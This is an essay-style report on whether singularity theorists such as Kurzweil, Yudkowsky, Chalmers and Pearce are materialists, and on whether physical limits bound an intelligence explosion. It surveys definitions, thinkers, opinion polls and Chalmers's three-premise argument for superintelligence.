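# Materialism among singularity theorists, and whether physical law bounds the singularity

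## What singularity, materialism and physical law mean here

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to follow or predict. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s, the statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument in 1965, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name. Many writers have since debated the idea. Here, a "singularity theorist" is anyone who has set out an argument about the singularity or about superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level), whether hopeful, fearful or neutral.

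Singularity theorists are sometimes described as materialists, who think that the mind is physical and the brain is a kind of machine, so another machine could do what it does. Some proponents describe their own views this way. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, an essay on their side, attributes much of the resistance to the idea of a singularity to a wish that the mind were more than "raw physics". Some enthusiasts are also accused of expecting the singularity to break the laws of physics.

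The two descriptions are in tension. A materialist thinks there is nothing outside the physical world, and so has nothing to appeal to when physics forbids something. Anyone who expects intelligence alone to overrule physics credits minds with a power that no physical thing has. Both descriptions could still be true, either of different people or of one person with inconsistent views. But "singularity", "materialist" and "law" each have several meanings, and the answer depends a good deal on which are used.

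### Senses of "singularity"

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. Four of them matter here.

Accelerating change is the oldest sense of "singularity". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". That remark doesn't require thinking machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this sense. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separated a modest version of it from a strong one. In the modest version, technology speeds up its own progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to date particular inventions in advance. When Sam Altman, the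 head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, so he was using the word in this sense.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which people cannot predict. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought that creating greater-than-human intelligence would bring it about, and that without such intelligence people would get only a glut of technical riches. Science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. The wall is a limit on what forecasters can foresee, and a mind that nobody can predict may still obey every physical law, just as a grandmaster baffles a novice without breaking the rules of chess. *Against The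 Singularity* objects to this sense on grounds that concern forecasting and hardly involve physics. It argues that data, models and computers improve faster than the world grows complicated, so the horizon keeps receding.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and each better machine could do the same again. Human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to explain how to control it.

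The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the one that designed it, or how long each round takes. Yudkowsky addresses the size of the gains by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In his version, each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Neither man's argument requires the process to go on forever, and Yudkowsky's assumes that it will reach limits. He says it produces minds orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more powerful than human ones "before it hits physical limits".

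A mathematical singularity is a point at which some quantity in an equation goes to infinity by a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a toy model of one in 1985. In the model, computer speed initially doubles every two years, and machines take over the research that produces the doublings. Once they run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four, so in the model infinitely many doublings have happened by the end of the fourth year.

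Infinite growth is impossible in a finite world, and hardly anybody seems to expect it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) points out that relativity and quantum mechanics stop the doublings from going on indefinitely, and that a finite supply of energy would do the same in a universe that had neither. Sandberg included "infinite progress" in his list but remarked that few, if any, find it plausible, with the possible exception of the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite state of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real infinity. Modellers use the equations to describe growth up to the point where they no longer fit.

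In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) nevertheless dismisses the technological singularity because, he argues, an infinity in a theory has always meant that the theory breaks down. An early model of the atom had electrons crashing into the nucleus, where the attraction became infinite. Physicists concluded that they needed a better model, which turned out to be quantum mechanics. Hut is right about infinities, but the growth he objects to is exponential (his example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and exponential growth doesn't reach infinity in finite time. He also warns against extending curves past the range where they hold. Kurzweil has to answer that objection, but Good doesn't, because his argument doesn't rely on extending a curve. Sandberg had complained eight years earlier that the word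 "singularity" leads people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Ord qualifies the infinite case by noting that some measures can become infinite without requiring an infinite amount of anything physical. For example, the average time a machine runs between mistakes goes to infinity if the machine becomes perfectly reliable. A finite world rules out an infinite amount of something physical, such as energy, completed operations or stored bits.

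### Materialism and what people confuse with it

Materialism, also called physicalism, is the view that everything that exists, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. On this view, two worlds that match particle for particle also match in every thought and feeling.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does. Pain, roughly, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature wince and avoid what injured it. The material doing the job doesn't matter, just as a clock can run on springs, quartz or dripping water. Substrate independence is the claim that the same mind could run on different materials, such as neurons or silicon.

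Materialism, functionalism and substrate independence are separate claims. A materialist may hold that pain is a certain kind of activity in living nerve tissue, in which case no silicon machine will ever feel pain. A functionalist need not be a materialist, because functionalism would count an immaterial soul as being in pain if it had a state that did the job of pain. Substrate independence adds the claim that something other than neurons can do everything neurons do. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop at the Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer maker, generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates but disagreed widely about the hardware. Some put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of a brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as wide as ten orders of magnitude. One of Vinge's routes to the singularity is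 to improve the human brain by biological means, which requires no claim about silicon.

Substrate independence can look like the opposite of materialism, because a mind that moves from brain to chip, as a program moves between computers, sounds like a soul. Geraci and Robinson, who write on science and religion, describe the roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil as believing in a universe split into mind and body, with a matching split between software and hardware. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes transhumanists (people who want to use technology to outgrow human biology) as reducing the mind to its biochemistry, and then to information, which they consider more fundamental.

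The software comparison alone doesn't make a theorist a dualist, someone who believes mind and matter are two different kinds of thing. Every program still runs on some machine. A theorist who says the pattern could exist without any physical carrier is no longer a materialist. The information-first view is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether information is physical.

Materialism is also distinct from atheism, the view that there are no gods, and from determinism. Thomas Hobbes was a materialist who thought God had a body, and the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart was an atheist who thought that only spirits exist. So a poll showing that AI researchers rarely believe in God would be weak evidence about whether they are materialists. Determinism is the view that the present state of the world, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. On the most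 common interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events happen by chance, so a materialist who accepts that interpretation is not a determinist.

### Stances on physical law

Suppose somebody wants to reach a star four light years away in less than four years, as measured by clocks on Earth. Relativity is an obstacle, and they could take any of four attitudes towards it.

Acceptance means that the known limit holds, and the trip takes at least four years even for a superintelligence. Looking for a loophole means thinking that known law permits a way around the limit. General relativity has solutions that contain wormholes, tunnels between distant places, and a traveller could use one to arrive early without ever outrunning light inside it, though nature may not contain a wormhole that a ship could use. Betting on new physics means expecting physicists to revise relativity one day, as they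 revised Newton's mechanics, and hoping that the revision removes the speed limit. Violation is the strange one, because it means that the speed limit is the true and final law and the ship exceeds it anyway.

If a law of nature is defined as what always holds, the idea of violating one has almost no content. A ship that travelled faster than light would show that the limit had never been a law, and people who had believed in violation would then believe in new physics. The idea makes sense only if laws are rules that something outside nature imposes and can suspend. That is the traditional idea of a miracle, and materialists don't believe in anything outside nature that could perform one. Supposing that the universe is a simulation doesn't help much. Its programmers might switch off what people call physics, but the true laws would be those of the programmers' world, which would still hold.

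The charge that enthusiasts expect broken physics usually shouldn't be taken literally. Often it can mean at most that they are betting on new physics. Physics has been revised before, but that record gives no reason to think the next revision will remove the particular limit someone dislikes. In other cases, the enthusiast has extended a curve past a physical limit without noticing. Something that doubles every two years grows by a factor of about 10^150 in a thousand years, but the observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms. Someone who publishes that curve has made a mistake, but the mistake isn't evidence that they believe physics will fail.

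### Level, rate and date

A limit may bound the final level of growth, its rate, or the date at which something happens. People can easily misjudge which of these it bounds, even when they all accept the limit.

A ceiling is the level at which growth stops. Physics sets some ceilings, though loose ones. Sandberg remarks that the physical bounds on storing information are very wide and at most rule out storing an infinite amount. Ord adds several ceilings that growth may reach much sooner, including the best performance possible with silicon chips and whatever is missing from the training data. These ceilings don't determine how fast growth is before it stops.

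The key quantity for rate is what Ord calls generation time, the length of one cycle of AI improving AI. It ranges from seconds for redesigning the software scaffold around a model, to months for improving pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training), to decades for developing a successor to the lithography machines that print chips. If cycles cannot get shorter than some minimum time, growth stays finite at every date, however much each cycle adds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, similarly ranks software as the fastest loop and building new chip factories as the slowest. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, could therefore take decades and end at an enormously high level of capability, or take weeks and end at a fairly low one.

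Physical law alone is almost no help in predicting dates. Deriving a date from a physical limit also requires a starting point and a number of steps. If takeoff needs twenty successive turns of the loop, each taking at least three months, it will last at least five years, but when it begins depends on research, money and politics. Good considered it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's forecast failed, but this does not weaken his argument, because no step in it involves a date.

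### What the evidence can settle

Texts and surveys can establish what theorists believed, or at least what they were willing to state, though people who write books about the singularity are not a random sample of those who work on AI. Philosophical argument can establish how these beliefs depend on each other, such as whether someone who rejects materialism must also reject superintelligence, without first proving materialism true or false.

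Physical limits hold only if the theories behind them are right, so calculations from present physics cannot refute someone who expects physics to change. They can show which parts of present physics would have to be wrong for that person to be right. Measurements show how far today's machines are from the limits, which matters because a distant limit constrains very little for a long time. Growth models show which speeds follow from which assumptions, and historical data can make some of those assumptions look implausible. Models and data may never settle whether a process would run to infinity. Ord shows that this depends on the process's whole course, so no finite stretch of measurements can confirm or exclude it without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

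## What singularity theorists believe about mind and matter

Most singularity theorists write about machines and mention their views on mind and matter in passing, such as in a reply to a critic or an interviewer. In this report, a theorist is a materialist if they have said that the mind is wholly physical or depends wholly on the physical, and a non-materialist if they have said there is more to the mind than that. If what they wrote is compatible with both views, they are undeclared. Many are, because a theorist can spend a career arguing for machine intelligence without saying what consciousness is.

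### Turing, Good and Vinge

Most later arguments about thinking machines go back to a paper by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical groundwork for the digital computer. Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator questions a person and a machine without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. A machine that fools the interrogator often enough passes, whether or not it feels anything. Turing then answered nine objections, and in some of the answers he revealed a little of his own metaphysics.

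The theological objection holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Turing said he accepted no part of this, but he answered it in the objector's own terms. He argued that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a mutation that gave it a suitable brain, and could do the same for a machine. Engineers who built such a machine would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates", and would no more be usurping God's power than parents do when they have children.

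Turing's reply shows that he thought a believer in souls could accept thinking machines, but he wasn't professing faith himself. He called the reply mere speculation and added that theological arguments didn't impress him, since people had once quoted the Book of Joshua against Copernicus. The reply establishes only that God could give a machine a soul, so someone who believes on other grounds that God reserves souls for people can go on believing it. *God, souls, and Turing*, a later defence of the theological objection, maintains that the objection is harder to dismiss than Turing and most of his readers have assumed.

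Turing wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", though he would have liked to discredit it. He thought that if people accepted telepathy, one of the first ideas they would give up is that our bodies move simply according to the known laws of physics and similar undiscovered ones. He considered telepathy quite a strong argument against his own position. He imagined a telepath who correctly names the suit of a hidden card 130 times out of 400, while a machine guessing at random manages 104. Random guessing averages 100 and would reach 130 less than once in a thousand attempts, so the interrogator would spot the man. Turing proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". He also wondered whether the interrogator's psychokinetic powers might act on the machine's random number generator and make the machine guess well too.

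Few scientists today would call that evidence overwhelming, but in 1950 Turing was prepared to give up the physical account of the human body. He still forecast that a machine would do well at the game within about fifty years, and he didn't think this forecast depended on materialism being true.

Turing granted that consciousness was mysterious, but he denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering whether machines can think. The nearest he came to materialism was an analogy with an onion. Each mental operation that can be explained mechanically is a skin, which we strip off to look for the real mind underneath. If we find only more skins, and the last has nothing in it, then the whole mind is mechanical. Turing didn't claim that this argument was convincing, and described it as "recitations tending to produce belief". He also argued that a creature whose behaviour follows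 natural laws is some sort of machine, and that nobody could ever search long enough to be sure that people follow no such laws. He leaned towards mechanism in these passages without declaring that the mind is mechanical.

Good and Vinge don't say whether they are materialists either, at least in the texts that made them famous. A dualist can accept Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as easily as a materialist can. Vinge reported agreement about nonbiological minds among the workshop's participants, but his own argument could hold with improved human brains alone.

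### The self as a pattern

Kurzweil has written far more about the subject than any of them and is harder to place. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, starts by asking whether he is the molecules of his body and brain. But those molecules turn over within weeks, he says, and even long-lived cells such as neurons swap their parts. He overstates this, since the DNA in most neurons of the cortex lasts a lifetime. He argues that the arrangement persists, just as water rushing past a rock keeps its shape while the water itself changes. So perhaps he is "a pattern of matter and energy that persists in time".

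Kurzweil then argues against his own view. Suppose somebody scans him in his sleep and builds a perfect copy. The copy has his pattern, but he is still in bed, so the copy can't be him. If they then destroy the original, he ceases to exist, however convincing the copy is. Now suppose they replace his brain bit by bit instead. The result is the same, because the old Ray is gone and a new one exists, so gradual replacement must also end his existence. Yet he also says that his body already replaces itself gradually all the time, and he doesn't resolve the problem.

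The puzzle bears on Geraci and Robinson's charge that Kurzweil divides the universe into mind and body. A believer in a separate soul could resolve it by saying that the original is the one with the soul. Kurzweil cannot resolve it because he allows only matter, energy and their arrangement. He reasons about personal identity like a materialist, at least in this essay.

Kurzweil treats consciousness as a first-person matter, and he says nobody can propose a consciousness detector without building philosophical assumptions into it. He said much the same in 2002 to an audience that included some of his religious critics, in an online discussion of a book of essays for and against him. The International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design (ISCID) held the discussion, and its *Live Moderated Chat* (2002) is the transcript. Kurzweil told the participants that he disagreed with people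 who conclude that consciousness is an illusion because science can't get at it. He said one could call consciousness the most important question there is, since morality rests on it. He left room for philosophy and for religion, "as a form of philosophy", to address what lies outside objective observation. He predicted that people would come to accept machines as conscious, but he called that a political and psychological prediction and not necessarily an ontological one (a claim about what really exists). These views are compatible with both materialism and its denial.

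In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil finally came close to taking a side. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he borrows panprotopsychism from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2013) defines panpsychism as the thesis that everything is conscious, or at least that the fundamental physical entities are. Panprotopsychism is the thesis that those entities are "protoconscious", meaning roughly that they have some property that falls short of experience but adds up to experience when enough of them combine in the right way. According to the review, Kurzweil treats consciousness as a fundamental force that doesn't reduce to an effect of other physical forces, and he holds that a certain complexity of information processing in the brain "awakens" it.

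Kurzweil's idea differs slightly from Chalmers's, because Chalmers is talking about properties that particles have and Kurzweil about something more like an extra force. Whether Kurzweil's view is still materialism depends on what "physical" means. He is no longer a materialist if it means whatever physicists' equations describe, since a basic force of consciousness lies outside that, but he may still be one if it includes a hidden inner nature of matter that the equations miss. Either way, "materialist" alone is now a poor description of the best-known singularity theorist. His expectations about machines don't seem to have changed. According to the same review, he argues that if an AI claims to be conscious, nobody has an ethical basis for insisting that only carbon-based creatures have an inner life.

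Moravec moved further from materialism. In *Mind Children* (1988) he located a person's identity in the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and dismissed the machinery that supports the process as "mere jelly". This is compatible with materialism, because the process still needs some machinery. But in the 1998 essay "Simulation, Consciousness, Existence" he argued that a simulated world and the minds in it exist whether or not any computer runs the simulation, much as a mathematical object exists whether or not anybody writes it down. On that view a mind needs no physical carrier, so by the rule used here Moravec was a non-materialist in 1998, even though he was a roboticist who rejected the idea of souls.

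### Materialists on the record

Yudkowsky is the clearest materialist among these theorists. In blog posts from the late 2000s, he defended reductionism, which he took to mean that reality has only its most basic physical level, and that higher levels such as aeroplanes and minds belong to people's models of reality. He also argued against the idea of philosophical zombies, creatures physically identical to people but with no experience. Non-materialists rely on that idea because, if zombies are possible, physical facts alone don't determine who is conscious.

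In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious. Yudkowsky said no, and recommended that humanity treat religion as a mistake, say "Oops" and get on with life. That answer alone shows only that he is an atheist. He came closer to discussing materialism when he called Bayes's theorem, the mathematical rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, a kind of second law of thermodynamics for thought. He said that a car can't run without dissipating entropy, and that nothing can form an accurate picture of the world without Bayesian structure somewhere inside it. The comparison implies that thinking, like an engine, obeys general laws.

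Horgan had described the singularity as an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them, because some people will be escapist whatever the facts about algorithms turn out to be. The same point applies to metaphysics, so whether a theorist is a materialist or believes in something more than matter doesn't affect the credibility of the forecast.

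David Wood, a British futurist whose business card calls him a "singularitarian", comes close to stating the materialist position outright. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he writes that the brain obeys the laws of physics, possibly including some that nobody fully understands yet, and that the more researchers learn about how it works, the more of its features they can copy in artificial systems. Some sceptics assert that mind doesn't reduce to matter, and Wood answers that this is unproven at best. He compares the mystery of mind to a conjuring trick. The audience can't imagine how the magician did it, but would be wrong to conclude that the magician has real powers.

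Like Turing seventy years earlier, Wood also addresses telepathy. He says critics who cite it must show both that the evidence is sound and that no artificial system could do the same. He doubts that telepathy exists, but says that if brains have it, artificial brains might communicate "via the same mechanism". This is a fair answer to someone who claims machine intelligence is impossible, since the burden of proof lies with the person making the claim. It is weaker as a positive case. A dualist who thinks telepathy passes between souls will say that there is no mechanism to copy, and Wood's reply works only if the brain produces telepathy by physical means, which is the point in dispute.

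Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of modern transhumanism, describes how he came to his views in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). In his early teens he was interested in what he called, with some embarrassment, "psychic stuff". As he learned more science he gave that up, along with traditional religion, and concluded that people would have to reach transcendence through science and technology instead. His listed influences include the philosophers Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett, both prominent materialists about the mind. But he also disagrees with much of Nietzsche, despite being fond of him, so the interview is stronger evidence that More is an atheist than that he is a materialist, though he is probably both.

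More also worried that the singularity would attract people who want to be saved. He feared a "Future Rapture", named after the Christian belief that the saved will suddenly leave for a better place, and complained about advocates of longer life who don't exercise or eat well because they expect medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil suggested that perhaps people are inclined towards salvation precisely in order to anticipate the singularity, and that religions hijacked that inclination. He was clearly less wary of religion than More.

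The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom is more careful than any of them. His 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" argues that unless civilisations like ours nearly always die out or lose interest before running detailed simulations of their ancestors, we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom explicitly assumes substrate independence, but he needs only a weak version of it, that a computer running the right program would in fact be conscious, not that this is a necessary truth. A dualist can accept that version if they think experience accompanies the right kind of processing wherever it happens. Bostrom doesn't say in the paper whether he is a materialist.

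The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), describes consciousness as the way information feels when a system processes it in certain complex ways. That makes him a materialist by the rule used here, because on this view the mind depends wholly on what the physical system does. His materialism is odd by older standards, because he also holds that physical reality is fundamentally a mathematical structure with no underlying substance.

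### Dualists, idealists and believers

Chalmers wrote the most thorough philosophical defence of the singularity, and he isn't a materialist. He is known for arguing that a complete description of the physical facts leaves open whether anybody is conscious. *The Coherence of Cosmic Minddust?*, a chapter on the British philosopher David Pearce's website HedWeb, stresses how little this view resembles the traditional doctrine of the soul. Chalmers's dualism involves no theology and no Cartesian soul that moves the body. One of the options he considers is at least weakly epiphenomenalist, which means that experience arises from brain activity but has little or no effect on it.

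Chalmers is more tentative in his later lecture, where he presents panpsychism as a synthesis of materialism and dualism, meant to keep what is best in the case for each, and then sets panprotopsychism against it as a rival. Both face the combination problem, which is to explain how a great many tiny experiences could add up to one person's mind. He leaves open whether anyone can solve it. He is less tentative about machines, and in his paper on the singularity he judges it unlikely that human processing is even close to the limits of what is physically possible.

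Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, rejects both materialism and Chalmers's dualism. The chapter on his site presents an "ideal monism" as the alternative. Idealism is the view that reality consists of experience. Pearce's version accepts all of physics but holds that what the equations describe is made of experience. His views on physical law match those of a strict physicalist.

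Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", is a panpsychist. He and Damien Broderick edited *Evidence for Psi* (2015), a collection of research reports that take telepathy, precognition and the like seriously. Broderick is an Australian science-fiction writer whose book *The Spike* was an early popular treatment of the singularity. Believing in psi doesn't make someone a non-materialist, because they could expect to find a physical mechanism behind it, as Wood does in his hypothetical case. Goertzel's panpsychism makes him a non-materialist, but the psi book alone doesn't show whether Broderick is one.

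Tipler believes in God and in the resurrection of the dead, and in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he argues for both from his cosmology. Yet he regards a human being as a kind of machine and the soul as a program running on the brain. He is as thorough a materialist about people as Yudkowsky is, though their views about God are nearly opposite.

Writers on the singularity often name the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who died in 1955, as a forerunner. Teilhard was not a materialist. He thought that matter has an inner, psychic side, and that evolution is drawing minds together towards a final union in God, which he called the Omega Point. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess argues that Kurzweil, like Teilhard and the German philosopher Hegel, sees history as heading towards a predetermined end. Bess objects that humankind's destiny looks "frighteningly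 open-ended". He may well be right, but thinkers can agree about where history is going and still disagree about what minds are. Marx, for example, took over Hegel's idea that history has a direction and made it materialist.

Organised religious transhumanism also exists on a small scale. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, holds that people may use technology to help them become more like God. The Christian Transhumanist Association describes work against illness and death as part of God's renewal of creation. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught that all spirit is matter of a finer kind, so a devout Mormon transhumanist can be both a theist and, in an unusual sense, a materialist.

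### What the surveys measured

Nobody picked the authors above at random, so their views can't show how common any position is. Surveys might do better, but there is no list of singularity theorists to sample from. The surveys cover related groups instead, and their questions are often about religion, when the interesting question is about minds.

In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, secular answers outnumbered religious or spiritual ones. Users of LessWrong, the forum that hosts many of Yudkowsky's posts, run a survey of the community most years, and most respondents call themselves atheists. The survey has also asked how probable they think it is that God, ghosts or magic exist. This question comes closer to measuring materialism, but a panpsychist who rejects the supernatural would give the same answer as a materialist.

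Both samples are self-selected, because people choose whether to join and then whether to fill in the form. If half of an association's 1,000 members are atheists, and a fifth of the atheists respond but only a tenth of everyone else, the organisers will receive 100 forms from atheists and 50 from the others. They will report that two thirds of members are atheists, when the true figure is one half. A bigger association wouldn't help, because the distortion comes from who answers. Even a perfect census of LessWrong would cover only a readership that gathered around one outspoken materialist, and not people who came to the subject through Kurzweil or Teilhard.

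In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and Chalmers asked academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking departments, to choose between physicalism and non-physicalism about the mind. About 1,800 took part. Around 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32% towards non-physicalism, while the rest gave other answers. On God, 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism.

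If the same people answered both questions, the gap between 67% and 52% means that at least 15 in every 100 leaned towards atheism without leaning towards physicalism. Treating a count of atheists as a count of materialists will therefore probably give too high a number. The 52% is also a baseline. If a modest majority of singularity theorists were materialists, that wouldn't distinguish them from philosophers in general, most of whom have no stake in the singularity.

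*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, reports the survey closest to this topic. In early 2025 they questioned 67 experts from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median expert gave a 90% probability that digital minds, defined as computer systems with subjective experience, are possible in principle. Chalmers could give the same answer for dualist reasons, so the result doesn't show that the experts are materialists. The sample also probably leans toward people who think digital minds are possible, since those who think them impossible have little reason to work on them.

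### The description religious critics give

Some of the movement's religious opponents call it materialist and explain what they mean by the term. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, wrote one of the replies to Kurzweil. In *The Primacy of the First Person*, he defines materialism as the position that only material things exist. He says it follows that, in people, "the mind must be entirely captured by the brain". He grants that material systems may be unpredictable and may have surprising emergent properties, but he objects that materialists have decided in advance which answers they will accept.

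In the 2002 discussion, Dembski asked Kurzweil how the first-person point of view can be anything but an illusion if an intelligence is a hierarchy of simpler intelligences, and what in the computation grounds it. Kurzweil answered that a human being has a coherent, though imperfect, organisation and is more than a loose association of processes. That explains why a person acts as one agent, but it doesn't answer Dembski's question of why there is a point of view at all.

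In ISCID's transcript, Jay Richards, a theologian by training and the editor of the book under discussion, argued instead from free will. He could easily imagine a computer acting from determinism or randomness, but found it very hard to see how one could choose freely. He admitted that it is also hard to see how people do, but said that they experience their freedom directly and should be more certain of it than of any theory that rules it out. Kurzweil agreed that his own free will was apparent to him, but said that it was apparent to nobody else, so nobody could use an objective test to tell him from a very accurate simulation. Richards suggested that people may be able to recognise a free agent intuitively. Kurzweil replied that this ability would still operate in the brain and body, and that the human genome, which characterises both, compresses to about 23 million bytes.

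The argument can't rest on this figure, because Richards doesn't accept that the genome and what grows from it make up the whole person. In Mind Matters (2019), a site critical of materialism that covers AI, he describes people as made "from the dust of the earth and the breath of God", material and spiritual at once. He thinks this explains better than Kurzweil can why people create new things. But Kurzweil's reply does show how far his materialism extends. He reasons as though the brain and body were everything when he considers what people can do, but he won't commit himself on what they feel.

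Richards also conceded that if there were really good reasons to think an AI exhibited freedom, he would conclude that something more than determinism and randomness was going on inside it. He would then credit the machine with intelligence without changing his view of the mind. This position is surprisingly close to Turing's suggestion that God could give an elephant a soul.

The critics' description of singularity theorists as materialists fits Yudkowsky and Wood, and very likely More, but not Chalmers or Pearce. The critics aimed it mostly at Kurzweil, who was already declining to call consciousness an illusion in 2002 and has since adopted a view that many materialists would reject. The critics tend to merge two claims, that a person is nothing but matter and that a machine could do whatever a person does. Many singularity theorists hold both, but others hold only the second.

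### How common materialism is, and what the theorists share

Of the fifteen modern theorists placed above, five count as materialists (Yudkowsky, Wood, Tegmark, Tipler and, probably, More), four as non-materialists (Chalmers, Pearce, Goertzel and the later Moravec) and five as undeclared, while Kurzweil is a borderline case. These counts don't show how common materialism is in the movement, because the non-materialists were listed for being exceptions. Materialism is probably the majority view, judging by how secular the movement's communities are and how much influence people like Yudkowsky have had in them, but no survey has measured it. The minority includes some of the best-known theorists, so it would be wrong to treat materialism as a requirement for belonging to the movement.

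Singularity theorists agree much more widely on a narrower claim, that machines can produce intelligent behaviour, up to and beyond what people produce. Turing built his test around this claim. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded a machine that writes a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing responded by imagining an oral examination in which a witness defends the wording of a sonnet. When asked why the first line compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, the witness answers that a spring day wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep this up. Turing left feelings out of his argument, and most singularity theorists have done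 the same. Wood says that the dangers of advanced AI don't depend on its being conscious, just as a cruise missile can kill without being conscious.

Those who make this claim often add that if the brain turns out to have some unexpected ability, builders of machines can use it too. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that ordinary computers therefore can't reproduce it. Kurzweil saw no evidence for this, and told the 2002 audience that if brains did compute that way, nothing would stop engineers from building machines that did too. Wood said the same about telepathy. This addition makes the claim very hard to refute, but also less informative, because the machine could be a laptop or a device that works by principles nobody has yet discovered.

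Not everyone accepts even this claim. Pearce agrees that digital computers can outperform people at many tasks, but he argues that they will never have unified experience and so can't investigate consciousness from the inside, which he thinks a full superintelligence would have to do. Dembski and Richards place much tighter limits on machines, because they think human choice and understanding depend partly on something non-physical.

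## Whether the argument for superintelligence depends on materialism

Chalmers is a dualist about consciousness who takes the prospect of superintelligence very seriously and accepts the argument for it. The physicist Penrose (1990) holds that mental states depend on the laws of physics, but he denies that a computer could do everything a human mind does and rejects a large part of the usual case for superintelligence. Whether their positions are consistent depends on where the argument relies on a claim about the nature of mind.

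### The three premises

Chalmers turned Good's argument into premises that an opponent can deny one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

1. People will create AI before long.
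2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much less rash than most singularity forecasts. Each premise is also qualified with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, an energy shortage or lack of interest.

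The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009. On his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), he complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, which he considered a serious fault in a philosophy talk. The published paper does define them, though "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" doesn't specify how to measure intelligence. Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that lets its possessor create systems with more of the same ability, and that brings other important abilities with it.

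The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since improving the process of conception doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, because a more faithful copy of an average brain is still average. Learning algorithms are more promising, since people can probably improve one that reaches human level or train it for longer.

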